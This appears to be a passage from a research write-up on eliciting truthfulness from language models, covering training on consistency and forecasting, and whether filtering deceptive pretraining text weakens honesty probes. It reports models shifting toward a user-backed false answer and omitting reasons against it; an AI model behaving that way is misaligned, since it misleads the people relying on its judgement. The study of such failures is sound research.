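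The study measured several ways models fail to seek the truth, including inconsistent beliefs, confirmation bias and a reluctance to offend. Training a model on one measure often left another unchanged or made it worse. Training for accurate forecasts made the model's forecasts more consistent, but training on consistency or any of the other measures did not make them more accurate. Across different system prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at judging academic papers.

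In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, users gave higher ratings to models with more consistent answers, but ratings are weak evidence about truth. The researchers call their study a first step and don't consider it conclusive. In another of their tests, models did worse when a user supported a false answer that was easy to justify, and they were less likely to mention reasons against it. A professor's opinion in the prompt may therefore change what a model concludes, as well as which feature a probe finds.

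### Could filtering make honesty harder to elicit?

Filtering deceptive text out of the pretraining data might weaken the signal that elicitation needs. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have compared elicitation on filtered and unfiltered models. Label-free methods find salient features, and a feature presumably becomes salient because it helps a model predict its training text. If deceptive text is rare, knowing whether a writer is lying seldom helps with prediction. In the toy model that Li and colleagues used to explain their results on toxic text, the directions of rare features also overlapped more with those of other features. The contrast between honest and dishonest speech could then be less salient than political leaning or writing style.

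Filtering deceptive text out of the pretraining data should affect some questions more than others. The filter would leave in sincere mistakes, so the model would still have reason to track whether claims are true, and asking "Is this claim true?" might work about as well as before. Asking "Does this reply state only what its writer believes?" would be more likely to fail, because the answer depends on the contrast between sincere and deceptive text, which filtering makes rare. A developer would need this second question to train an honest reference model.

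Filtering out deceptive text could also help because a model that has read fewer scams may represent "what a scammer would say" less strongly, making a search less likely to mistake that consistent point of view for the model's beliefs. But most of the competing points of view in these experiments came from honest text. Even a perfect filter for deception would leave in political opinions, deference to experts and sincere misconceptions.
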